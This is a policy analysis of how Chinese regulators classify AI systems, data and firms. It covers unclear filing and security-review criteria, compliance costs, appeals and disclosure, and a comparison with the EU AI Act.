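1. A firm's duties depend on the category that its system, data or business falls into.
2. Some criteria for these categories are unpublished, and others are open-ended.
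3. A firm therefore can't work out its category from public texts.
4. So it does more than the law requires, holds back its product, or asks the regulator.

The table scores the main criteria on publication, definiteness and reasons.

| Criterion | Published? | Definite? | Reasons for decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-opinion criterion for filing | Yes | No, though practice is fairly settled | Partly; officials must explain why they refuse an algorithm filing |
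| Content tests before launch | Yes | Partly; the pass rates are numbers, but borderline answers need judgement | Feedback to the company |
| Protection level of a network | Yes | Partly; a fixed table, but the grader judges the harm | Police can ask for a new grade |
| Important data | Partly; many sector catalogues are unpublished | Partly; some fields have numbers | In general terms only |
| Exporting data that no authority has declared important | Yes | Yes | None needed |
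| Critical information infrastructure | Partly; sector rules are unpublished | No, until a notice arrives | Notice of the result |
| Cybersecurity review: foreign listing with data on over 1 million users | Yes | Yes | Varies by case |
| Cybersecurity review: other risks to national security | Yes | No | Detailed for Didi, minimal for Micron |
| Foreign investment review | Partly; the fields, but not the deciding factors | No | One sentence for Manus |
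| High-risk AI in finance | Yes | Mostly | The bank's own committee decides |
| Companion services: user numbers | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Companion services: possible effects on national security | Yes | No | The company makes the first judgement |
| Second ethics review | Yes | No | Yes, to the applicant |
| Draft risk levels | Yes, as a draft | Partly | No duty yet |

Authorities have published 11 of these 14 criteria in full and the other three in part, though splitting the criteria differently would change the totals. Only four are definite or nearly so, which makes vague wording a more common problem than secrecy. Secrecy matters most in a few decisions with large consequences, such as which systems count as critical infrastructure and who may buy an AI company.

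### Two firms, two answers

Suppose a travel agency in Chengdu adds a filed model to its booking site. Any customer can use it, so the agency must register the application, assess its security and grade its network under the protection scheme. The agency can use public texts to rule out most other categories, unless it holds a lot of personal information or its virtual guide becomes a long-term companion.

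A second company forecasts electricity demand for power grids and wants a foreign investor. It can't tell from public texts whether its training data count as important data, whether its customers' systems count as critical infrastructure, or whether the state would accept the investor, though it can ask about each.

The complaint therefore holds for the grid company but mostly fails for the travel agency. Its third claim is too strong because a vague criterion can still have a predictable result. The agency couldn't tell from the wording of the public-opinion criterion whether it applies, but regulators apply it to almost every public service, as any competent lawyer knows. This is still less predictable than a clear text would be, because officials can change their practice without amending the rules.

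All three responses in the fourth claim occur. Companies file when they may not need to, some platforms suspended role-play characters when the companion rules arrived, and firms consult their local cyberspace office. The list omits companies that carry on and hope to avoid detection. The CAC's April 2026 campaign targeted providers that had skipped mandatory filing, so this group is large enough to concern regulators. Some of them may have misread the rules, and others may have knowingly ignored them.

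### What it costs to be unsure

China Briefing reports that intermediaries charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for each generative AI filing. The article gives no source for these prices, and its publisher sells compliance advice, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

Even the top price would be a small cost for the industry as a whole. If all 1,245 services on the CAC's list at the end of October 2026 had paid 80,000 yuan, the total would be just under 100 million yuan, about one ten-thousandth of the size of China's core AI industry, which passed 1 trillion yuan in 2025.

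Low fees help to explain why companies file unnecessarily. Suppose a company doubts that its coding assistant needs filing. Filing would cost 80,000 yuan, losing the product would cost 2 million yuan, and regulators would catch half of all unfiled services. Filing is then cheaper if the company sees more than an 8 per cent chance that the duty applies. At a fee of 15,000 yuan, that threshold falls to 1.5 per cent.

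This calculation leaves out staff time, changes to the model and delay. Delay can matter far more than the fee to a start-up with six months of cash. Xie and Zhao reported two to three months for algorithm filing in 2023, based on lawyers' experience. This is useful evidence, but it is three years old and doesn't cover the more demanding filing of large models.

#### Apple's long wait

Apple is the best-known example of delay. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign device makers would have a "simple and straightforward approval process" if they used already approved Chinese models. Otherwise they faced a "difficult and long process", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). The advice was practical, but other companies received it through a newspaper interview.

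Apple chose Alibaba as its partner, and the two submitted several AI products for approval in 2025. By June the applications had stalled, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.6 Apple Intelligence Launch in China Delayed* (2025). The CAC put the service on its approved list on July 15, 2026, according to Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026). That was more than 13 months after the news of the delay.

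Approval didn't lead to an immediate launch. On October 14, Tate reported in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) that mainland users still didn't have Apple Intelligence, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere. The next day in Shanghai, Tim Cook spoke of the approval, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

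Apple's case is weak evidence that unclear criteria delay products. Apple knew that a service for the Chinese public needed approval. The Financial Times, as quoted by 9to5Mac, attributed the delay to growing geopolitical uncertainty between China and the United States. Its sources were two unnamed people, and the technology sites that repeated the explanation did not independently confirm it.

But a company also needs to know roughly how long a duty will take to fulfil, and Apple had little basis for an estimate. It had apparently followed the official's advice and still waited more than a year. One possible explanation is that Apple planned to use Alibaba's latest models, which may have needed their own approval.

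#### Data exports

Unclear or excessive rules can also slow down the officials who apply them. Brussee (2026) writes in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* that the 2022 measures on data exports caused "mass paralysis" in local CAC offices. Officials approved only a handful of exports in the first year or two, and the CAC reversed many of the restrictions in 2024. Brussee mentions the episode only briefly and gives no exact count of approvals, but the reversal suggests the disruption was serious.

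### When is a vague criterion worth having?

Vague criteria are sometimes the cheaper choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, distinguishes two kinds of legal command by when they get their content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. A court or official settles much of the content of a standard afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. (This legal sense of "standard" has nothing to do with technical standards such as GB/T 45654.)

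A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard but less to use, because a standard requires each person to work out what it means and each official to apply it afresh. So a rule is the better choice if the extra work of drafting it is less than the work saved per case multiplied by the number of cases.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise filing criterion would cost the CAC 5 million yuan more to research and write than a vague phrase. If it saved companies and officials 10,000 yuan per case, it would pay for itself after 500 cases. The CAC had listed 2,200 filed or registered generative AI services by the end of October 2026, and with that many cases, a saving of about 2,300 yuan each would cover the extra cost. Precise rules work best for common, repetitive decisions like these.

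Foreign takeovers of Chinese AI companies are much rarer and more varied. A detailed rule for them could take a lot of work to write and still fail to cover the next unusual deal. That makes a reasonable case for a general standard, though two further conditions also matter.

Firms have to be able to learn from earlier decisions. In Kaplow's analysis, a precedent can give a standard much of the clarity of a rule for later cases. The Manus decision could have done this by explaining how a Singapore company came under the measures, but it was only one sentence long, so the next buyer can learn very little from it.

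A standard also works better when a wrong guess is easy to correct. A bank that misjudges the risk of a tool can often add a human reviewer. Undoing a $2 billion takeover is much harder, which strengthens the case for early guidance even if such deals are rare.

Kaplow's trade-off gives little reason to leave the criteria for critical infrastructure unpublished. Sector regulators have already done the work of writing rules, but suppliers get no benefit from rules they can't read. Keeping the details from attackers may be a good enough reason for secrecy. Even so, a regulator could let an operator tell bidders in confidence that its system has been identified as critical, before they spend money preparing an offer.

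### Guessing from other people's trouble

Vagueness can change behaviour in ways that compliance costs don't capture. *Amplifying Silence* (Stern and Hassid, 2012) examines what keeps most Chinese journalists and lawyers in line, given that punishment, imprisonment and violence affect far fewer than 1 per cent of them.

The course notes *Week 13* quote a definition of the "control parable" as "stories about transgression that counsel caution and restrict political possibilities". Colleagues tell such stories to explain why somebody got into trouble, and the explanation is often a guess. Ambiguous new regulations can also produce these stories.

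The study didn't cover AI companies. A chatbot provider can get a filing number, which gives it some assurance that officials have accepted its service, but a reporter working on a sensitive story usually can't get anything similar. Self-censorship through guesswork therefore explains filing decisions less convincingly.

Excessive caution seems more likely in takeovers. After the Manus decision, a founder might guess that the problem was the technology, the data, the move to Singapore or the American buyer. A cautious founder would avoid all four, although perhaps only one mattered to the authorities. If the authorities had named it, the other three could have been safe.

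Uncertainty about the rules may also affect what models will discuss. A provider that doesn't know whether a summary of flood complaints threatens social stability has a reason to steer its model away from local government altogether. The limit on refusing ordinary questions discourages this, but the provider writes its own question bank and could leave out the awkward ones. Researchers have found refusals and evasions in Chinese models, but obedience to clear bans would explain these just as well as uncertainty, so they can't show how much uncertainty contributes.

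### Arguments for leaving the criteria open

Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by filing, and many do. China Briefing reports that more than 700 models were registered with the CAC at the end of 2025. By October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services, which suggests roughly 50 successful filings a month. For an ordinary chatbot, filing is therefore a good answer to the complaint that firms can't predict their duties.

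However, the lists include only successful filings. In January 2024 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that China had 238 large language models, of which about 40 had approval. The other 200 or so could have been internal tools, models awaiting approval, models refused approval or models whose makers never applied. Filing a model also doesn't settle whether its training data count as "important data" or whether a foreign investor may buy the company.

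Defenders can add that technology moves too fast for fixed lists. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI 132 days after ChatGPT appeared, and Brussee found that the term had not appeared in any earlier CAC policy document. A fixed list from early 2022 would probably have left out chatbots.

This is a better reason to update lists than to do without them. Beijing issued a new edition of its data-export list within two years. Lists of uses also go out of date more slowly than lists of technologies, because a bank will still approve credit whatever kind of model it uses. The public-opinion phrase dates from 2017, so the CAC has had nine years to explain how the phrase applies to services that talk to one user at a time.

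Precise thresholds can also encourage evasion. A companion app with 95,000 monthly users could send new customers to a second app under another name, so that neither reaches 100,000. Regulators could prevent much of this by counting users across all apps with the same owner. The companion measures already let provincial offices demand an assessment below the threshold, so the threshold can settle ordinary cases even if it doesn't catch every attempt at evasion.

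### Is lenient enforcement enough?

In her 2024 working paper *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang argues that the rules look stricter than they are. The Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back. Zhang reads the generative AI measures mainly as a signal to officials and investors that Beijing wanted the industry to grow.

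The early record supports this view. Regulators approved services from 11 companies on August 31, 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect, and had approved more than 40 models and applications by the following January. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office. Zhang also found that no authority had yet used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an AI-related infringement.

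That record ends in early 2024. Since then the CAC has run its 2026 campaign against unfiled services and ordered the Sichuan mini-app offline, so a company can no longer count on the CAC overlooking it. Penalties are still often mild. The Jiangsu company, for example, received a warning.

Leniency also depends on officials' priorities, which can change faster than the law. Zhang attributes the mild approach partly to a weak economy and rivalry with the United States. A few years earlier, the state had carried out a sweeping crackdown on technology companies. Financial regulators published draft rules on online lending on November 2, 2020, and Ant Group's huge share offering was halted the next day. In February 2023, two months before a draft rule on generative AI came out, authorities told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

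Zhang also describes this classification problem in local rules. In 2022, Shanghai and Shenzhen adopted AI regulations that require high-risk applications to be assessed in advance and treat the rest more lightly. Neither regulation explains how to classify an application. Zhang thinks the cities left this open to avoid stifling growth, and that such provisions are often formalities. A company in Shanghai may therefore face little practical risk from the lack of criteria, but it still can't show that it classified its product correctly.

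### Can companies get the rules changed?

Companies can sometimes remove a vague or excessive duty before it takes effect. The April 2023 draft on generative AI would have made providers responsible for everything their models produced. Chinese experts published criticism of the draft and sent it to the CAC. The final version, released 64 days after the comment period closed, exempted research and internal use. It also required providers to take adequate precautions against banned content instead of guaranteeing that none appeared.

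Chen and Xu argue more broadly in *State, Society, and Market* that companies and society help shape China's AI norms along with the state. They base this argument on content regulation and the protection of minors from addiction.

Brussee's results suggest that this influence is weakest where national security is most involved. The study compares the drafts and final texts of 25 CAC documents issued between 2014 and 2023. One of its measures is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions divided by the number that appear in either version, so a score of 1 means identical vocabulary.

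| Subject | CAC's likely preferences | Median similarity of draft and final text |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection, including personal information | Weak | 0.53 |
| Online content, critical infrastructure, the CAC's own procedures | Strong | 0.78 |

Documents issued jointly by more agencies also tended to change more. The Cybersecurity Review Measures were the exception. They had 13 issuing bodies but very few changes, and they contain some of the least definite criteria in the table. The companion rules of 2026 fall outside the study but show something similar. Their final text dropped two vague triggers for assessment and kept the one about national security.

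These findings call for caution because Brussee judged the strength of the CAC's preferences from each document's subject, and 25 pairs is a small sample. The CAC doesn't publish the comments it receives, so some changes may have come from private negotiations between agencies. A text can also change a great deal without becoming clearer.

Consultation can make planning harder for a while. In a DigiChina forum on the generative AI draft, none of the ten experts explicitly raised the possibility of a major rewrite. A company that began preparing to comply with the draft in April 2023 could have spent three months on duties that never took effect.

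### How the EU compares

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a longer list to work from. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways AI can be classified as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity check. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy.

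A European bank can therefore look up its credit model in a list, much as a Chinese bank can under the 2026 guiding opinions. Europe and China differ more for companies outside finance, because China has no comparable list for AI in general.

The European list isn't fully definite either. Under Article 6, a system with a use listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act gave the Commission until February 2, 2026 to provide guidance on such cases, and the Commission published a draft on May 19. The draft's examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk are not exhaustive, and the Commission may update them.

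The comparison also makes Europe look better than it should if it sets EU product rules beside Chinese security reviews. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it rarely has to define a threat to the state. European governments also rely on broad terms when they examine foreign takeovers. The EU's 2019 regulation on investment screening, for example, used the phrase "security or public order".

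China and Europe differ more sharply in timing. China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, about a month after they were published, but TC260's detailed test requirements followed only in 2024, so companies had to comply before they could read the final tests. Europe published its list of high-risk uses first, in 2024, and draft guidelines later. An amendment then postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as National Law Review reported in July 2026. Companies in Europe therefore have years to work out which category they fall into, but people whose loan applications depend on a faulty credit model have to wait longer for the Act's protections.

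## Can anyone check how a system was classified?

Three parties might want to check how a regulator classified a system. The firm knows its own product, so it mainly needs the regulator's reasons. A court or higher authority also needs the regulator's evidence. Members of the public, including independent researchers, start without the facts about the system or the regulator's reasons.

| Who checks | What they need | What they usually get |
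|---|---|---|
| The firm | The criterion, the facts officials relied on, and their reasons | A filing number, a request for corrections, or a notice; reasons for a penalty or a refused algorithm filing |
| A court or higher authority | All of this, plus the regulator's evidence | The regulator's file, if the law allows a challenge |
| The public | The criterion, and enough facts about the product and the decision to apply it | A few details in a public list, and short enforcement notices |

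### What the algorithm register shows

Pi and colleagues compared China's algorithm register with one kept by the British government to study what outsiders get from each. They collected the official documents on each register, 17 for China and nine for the UK, including rules, user manuals and blank forms. They compared the registers' aims, legal basis, coverage, information requirements and publication practices, then analysed the public entries.

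By November 2025 the Chinese register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and about 76 per cent of the organisations had only one. Tencent had the most entries (33), followed by ByteDance (23) and Baidu (19). The top five organisations hold 105 entries, less than 2 per cent of the total, which seems inconsistent with the study's description of repeat entries as concentrated among a few leading companies.

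The CAC receives far more information than it publishes:

| Subject | What companies submit | What the CAC publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Business licence, identity documents of the people responsible | Company name |
| Algorithm | Data sources, model design, risk controls, security self-assessment | Algorithm name and category |
| Product | Functions, monthly active users, protection for minors | Product name and main purpose |
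| Large models only | Service agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | None of these documents |
| Result | | Filing number |

The self-assessment forms for recommendation and ranking algorithms mainly cover bias, manipulation and users' control, while those for generative AI emphasise national security, misinformation and harmful output. The completed forms would therefore show how each company interprets national security, but only officials can read them.

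Suppose a researcher doubts that a diary app with AI replies should have had to file. The published entry gives the app's name and purpose, but not whether users can share their diaries, how many people use the app, or why the CAC accepted that the public-opinion criterion applied. The researcher could download the app to check whether it allows sharing, but would not learn the user numbers or the CAC's reasoning that way.

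There are good reasons to withhold some of the material. A published list of blocked keywords would help people get around the filter, and a model's design may be a trade secret. Neither reason applies to a rough range for the number of monthly users.

The register is still useful for studying the industry as a whole. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. But the CAC publishes the lists in batches as Word documents, with no search page, so anyone analysing them all has to combine them by hand.

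#### The British register

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that public bodies use. Anyone can search its records online, and there were about 80 in 2025. Each record describes the tool's design, data, human review and risks, among other things. But no regulator approves the records, and a department that fails to publish one faces no formal penalty.

One British record shows the weakness of this approach. In 2022 Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published an entry for a tool that grades the risk of future domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool came into use. By 2025 the police had put the tool on hold, but the entry did not mention that decision or include the assessment. Readers could at least see that the assessment was missing, which they could not do with a Chinese entry.

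Pi and colleagues don't judge whether either register is effective. The Chinese register covers mainly private companies and the British one covers the state's own tools, so comparing them can't show whether the UK would get equally detailed public records from companies with trade secrets to protect.

### How a company could appeal

A company that disagrees with an official decision can apply for administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews the decision, or go to court. Suppose the CAC refuses a start-up's chatbot filing. On paper, the challenge would go as follows:

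1. **Apply for reconsideration.** The start-up has 60 days under Article 20 of the Administrative Reconsideration Law. Article 25 makes State Council departments the reviewers of their own decisions, which would send the case back to the CAC.
2. **Read the file.** Article 47 lets the start-up see the CAC's evidence, but not if the material involves state secrets or might endanger national security or social stability.
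3. **Go to court.** If it loses, the start-up has 15 days to sue under Article 45 of the Administrative Litigation Law. It could instead ask the State Council for a ruling, which would be final.
4. **Argue the case.** The CAC has to prove that its decision was lawful (Article 34). The court can annul the decision on grounds such as weak evidence, misuse of the law or clear unreasonableness (Article 70).

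The burden of proof helps the start-up, because the CAC can't simply assert that the chatbot failed. But the court can't annul the CAC's rules. Under Article 53, the start-up can request a review only of lower-ranking official documents that the decision relied on.

#### Is a filing a decision at all?

The start-up may first have to persuade the court that the refusal affected its legal rights. Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of filing. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, wants the law to treat algorithm filing as an "administrative fact", roughly a step that officials record without deciding anyone's rights. Treating it this way would make a refusal harder to challenge in court.

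Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, looks at filing in general, which appears in about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations. Wang concludes that filing is an administrative act without a settled form. In Wang's view, a filing duty exists to give officials information and doesn't forbid the activity. Wang also criticises filings that work as licences in practice.

Large-model filing looks much like such a licence, since a company has to wait for approval before launch. If a court ruled that it was one, Article 38 of the Administrative Licensing Law would require the CAC to explain every refusal in writing and tell the company how to appeal. But under Article 17, a departmental rule can't create a licence. Accepting the start-up's argument could therefore cast doubt on the whole filing system, which would give a judge a strong reason to decide the case on narrower grounds.

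No company seems to have contested an AI filing or any other AI classification in a published case. The lack of cases is weak evidence that companies are satisfied. If officials tell a company to revise its model, the company may have no final refusal to challenge, and it will need the same officials' approval when it resubmits. A first court judgment can take six months, so changing the model is usually quicker. Some companies may also have used reconsideration without it becoming public.

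#### Decisions that no court can review

The law rules out an appeal in the most serious cases. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions on foreign investment final, and Article 24 of the Data Security Law does the same for data handling. Courts can't hear a case when a law gives the government the final decision.

Meta therefore couldn't ask a Chinese court to settle the question of jurisdiction over Manus. Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) noted that the announcement left this question open.

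It is less certain that data-export decisions are final. Under Article 13 of the 2022 export measures, a company can ask the CAC to reassess a refusal within 15 working days, and the second result is final. But only a law passed by the NPC or its Standing Committee can keep a case out of court, and the measures are a departmental rule. An exporter could reasonably argue that it can still sue, although few companies would want to be the first to do so.

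### Asking for the reasons

A researcher usually can't sue over how a company's system was classified, because a claimant needs a legal interest in the decision. But anyone can request government information under the State Council's Regulation on Open Government Information without giving a special reason. The authority has 20 working days to answer and can extend this by another 20.

Suppose the researcher asks the CAC for its assessment of a popular chatbot. The CAC would have several grounds for refusing:

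- **State secrets and security.** Article 14 bars the release of state secrets, and also of information that might endanger national security, public security, economic security or social stability.
- **Trade secrets.** Article 15 protects information whose release would harm the company, unless the company agrees or secrecy would seriously affect the public interest.
- **Internal papers.** Article 16 lets authorities withhold discussion records, drafts and enforcement files.
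- **New analysis.** Article 38 lets them refuse requests that would require them to process existing information, such as counting refused filings by reason.

The security ground is the hardest to overcome. Officials can classify a system as a possible threat to national security, then withhold their reasons because publishing them might also threaten national security. The CAC withheld its security findings on Didi for this reason. Article 14 applies even if the information has no formal secrecy grade.

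The public interest can also justify disclosure. Under Article 15, an authority can release a company's secrets if withholding them would seriously harm the public interest. A parents' group could cite this rule to request the safety assessment of a chatbot that had given dangerous advice to children. The authority decides whether the harm is serious enough, so it could still refuse.

Under Article 37, an authority must release the parts of a document that it can safely separate from the rest. A narrow request for the criterion that the CAC applied to a product is therefore more likely to succeed than a request for the whole file. If the authority refuses, the researcher must apply for reconsideration before suing. It is unclear how the regulation applies to papers that the CAC holds in its other role as the office of a Party commission.

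### What enforcement notices reveal

Penalty decisions should in principle be easier to check. Article 59 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires a formal decision to state the facts, evidence, legal basis and routes of appeal. Article 48 requires authorities to publish penalty decisions that have a certain social impact. In practice, outsiders often see only a press notice.

Some of these notices name products. In May 2025 the National Cybersecurity Information Center listed 35 apps that had collected too much personal data, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). In April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance services and the rules they had broken by failing to label AI content, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

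Other notices give much less information. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) quotes the regulators describing their targets as "a batch of" apps. For its 2026 campaign, the CAC issued a notice on the first phase in July and another on the second in September.

| Notice | Does it name the companies or products? | Does it cite a specific rule? | What does it explain? |
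|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, labelling | Yes | Yes | The services did not clearly label AI content |
| July 2026, first phase | Only companies it praises | No | Types of violation, with totals |
| September 2026, second phase | Partly, with letters replaced by asterisks | No | AI agents contained sexual and other content harmful to minors |

The July notice is the most relevant to classification because failure to file was one of the campaign's targets. Authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. The notice doesn't show how many of these had failed to file rather than, for example, used poisoned data or left out labels. It names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek for good work. Huawei, for instance, had added a check for generative AI filings to its app store.

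Local notices have the same problem. Shanghai's 2025 campaign took down about 2,700 AI agents, and unregistered services were one of its six targets, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The total doesn't separate products that broke a content rule from harmless ones that lacked the right paperwork.

The September notice hides part of each app's name, as in "N**t". It does the same for individuals' social media accounts, where this makes sense. Hiding the name of a commercial product makes less sense, because other developers can't look at the product and learn what went wrong.

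The clearest notices also tend to concern faults that outsiders could check anyway. Anyone could open the ByteDance apps and look for missing labels. Without the regulator's reasoning, it is harder to judge whether an app should have filed. Even the CAC's bulletin on the Sichuan and Jiangsu companies, which cited the 2018 provisions, did not give that reasoning.

### Do regulators see enough?

Defenders of the rules can reply that oversight doesn't depend on the public. Chinese regulators receive information that regulators in many other countries can't routinely demand. According to Chambers, developers filing a public AI system must disclose its core features, including its technical documentation, human oversight, content moderation, and tests of accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 19 of the generative AI measures also requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms during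 inspections.

A regulator that can test a chatbot and keep it off the market can prevent harm that a well-informed journalist could only report afterwards, and this is a strong point in favour of the Chinese system. Pi and colleagues found no register of private companies' AI systems in Europe, although the EU's AI Act provides for one covering high-risk systems.

The argument works better for large models, which officials test, than for ordinary algorithms. Pi and colleagues describe the review of ordinary algorithms as a procedural check through an online system. If officials check only that a company has uploaded its self-assessment, even a detailed one does not protect anyone.

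It is also unclear whether officials have the capacity to check registrations. The 5,822 entries average nearly 150 a month since the first list in August 2022, and each comes with a technical report. Pi and colleagues couldn't observe how officials verify these reports or whether they have enough staff to do it. The 2026 police inspections suggest that officials miss a good deal at registration, but also that one agency can find problems in services another has already registered.

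But these inspections checked whether the companies complied. Officials are well placed to catch a company that understates its risks, but they are much less likely to catch their own mistakes, such as demanding a filing that the law doesn't require or treating similar products differently in two provinces. The national CAC's second review of large models may correct some local errors, but it leaves no public record of any corrections.

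Chambers reports that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on foreign software services or overseas infrastructure. This caution could be sensible, since servers abroad are difficult to inspect. But researchers can't tell from the public lists whether officials apply it consistently, because the lists omit refused applications and products' hosting arrangements.

*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) recommends clear notices telling companies what to correct, separate review standards for different classes of algorithm, and more sharing of filing information between agencies. These changes would help companies and officials more than the public. Liu also criticises the lack of a proper system for disclosing filing information. The CAC could start by adding a column to its existing lists showing which criterion each service met. This would not reveal keywords or source code.
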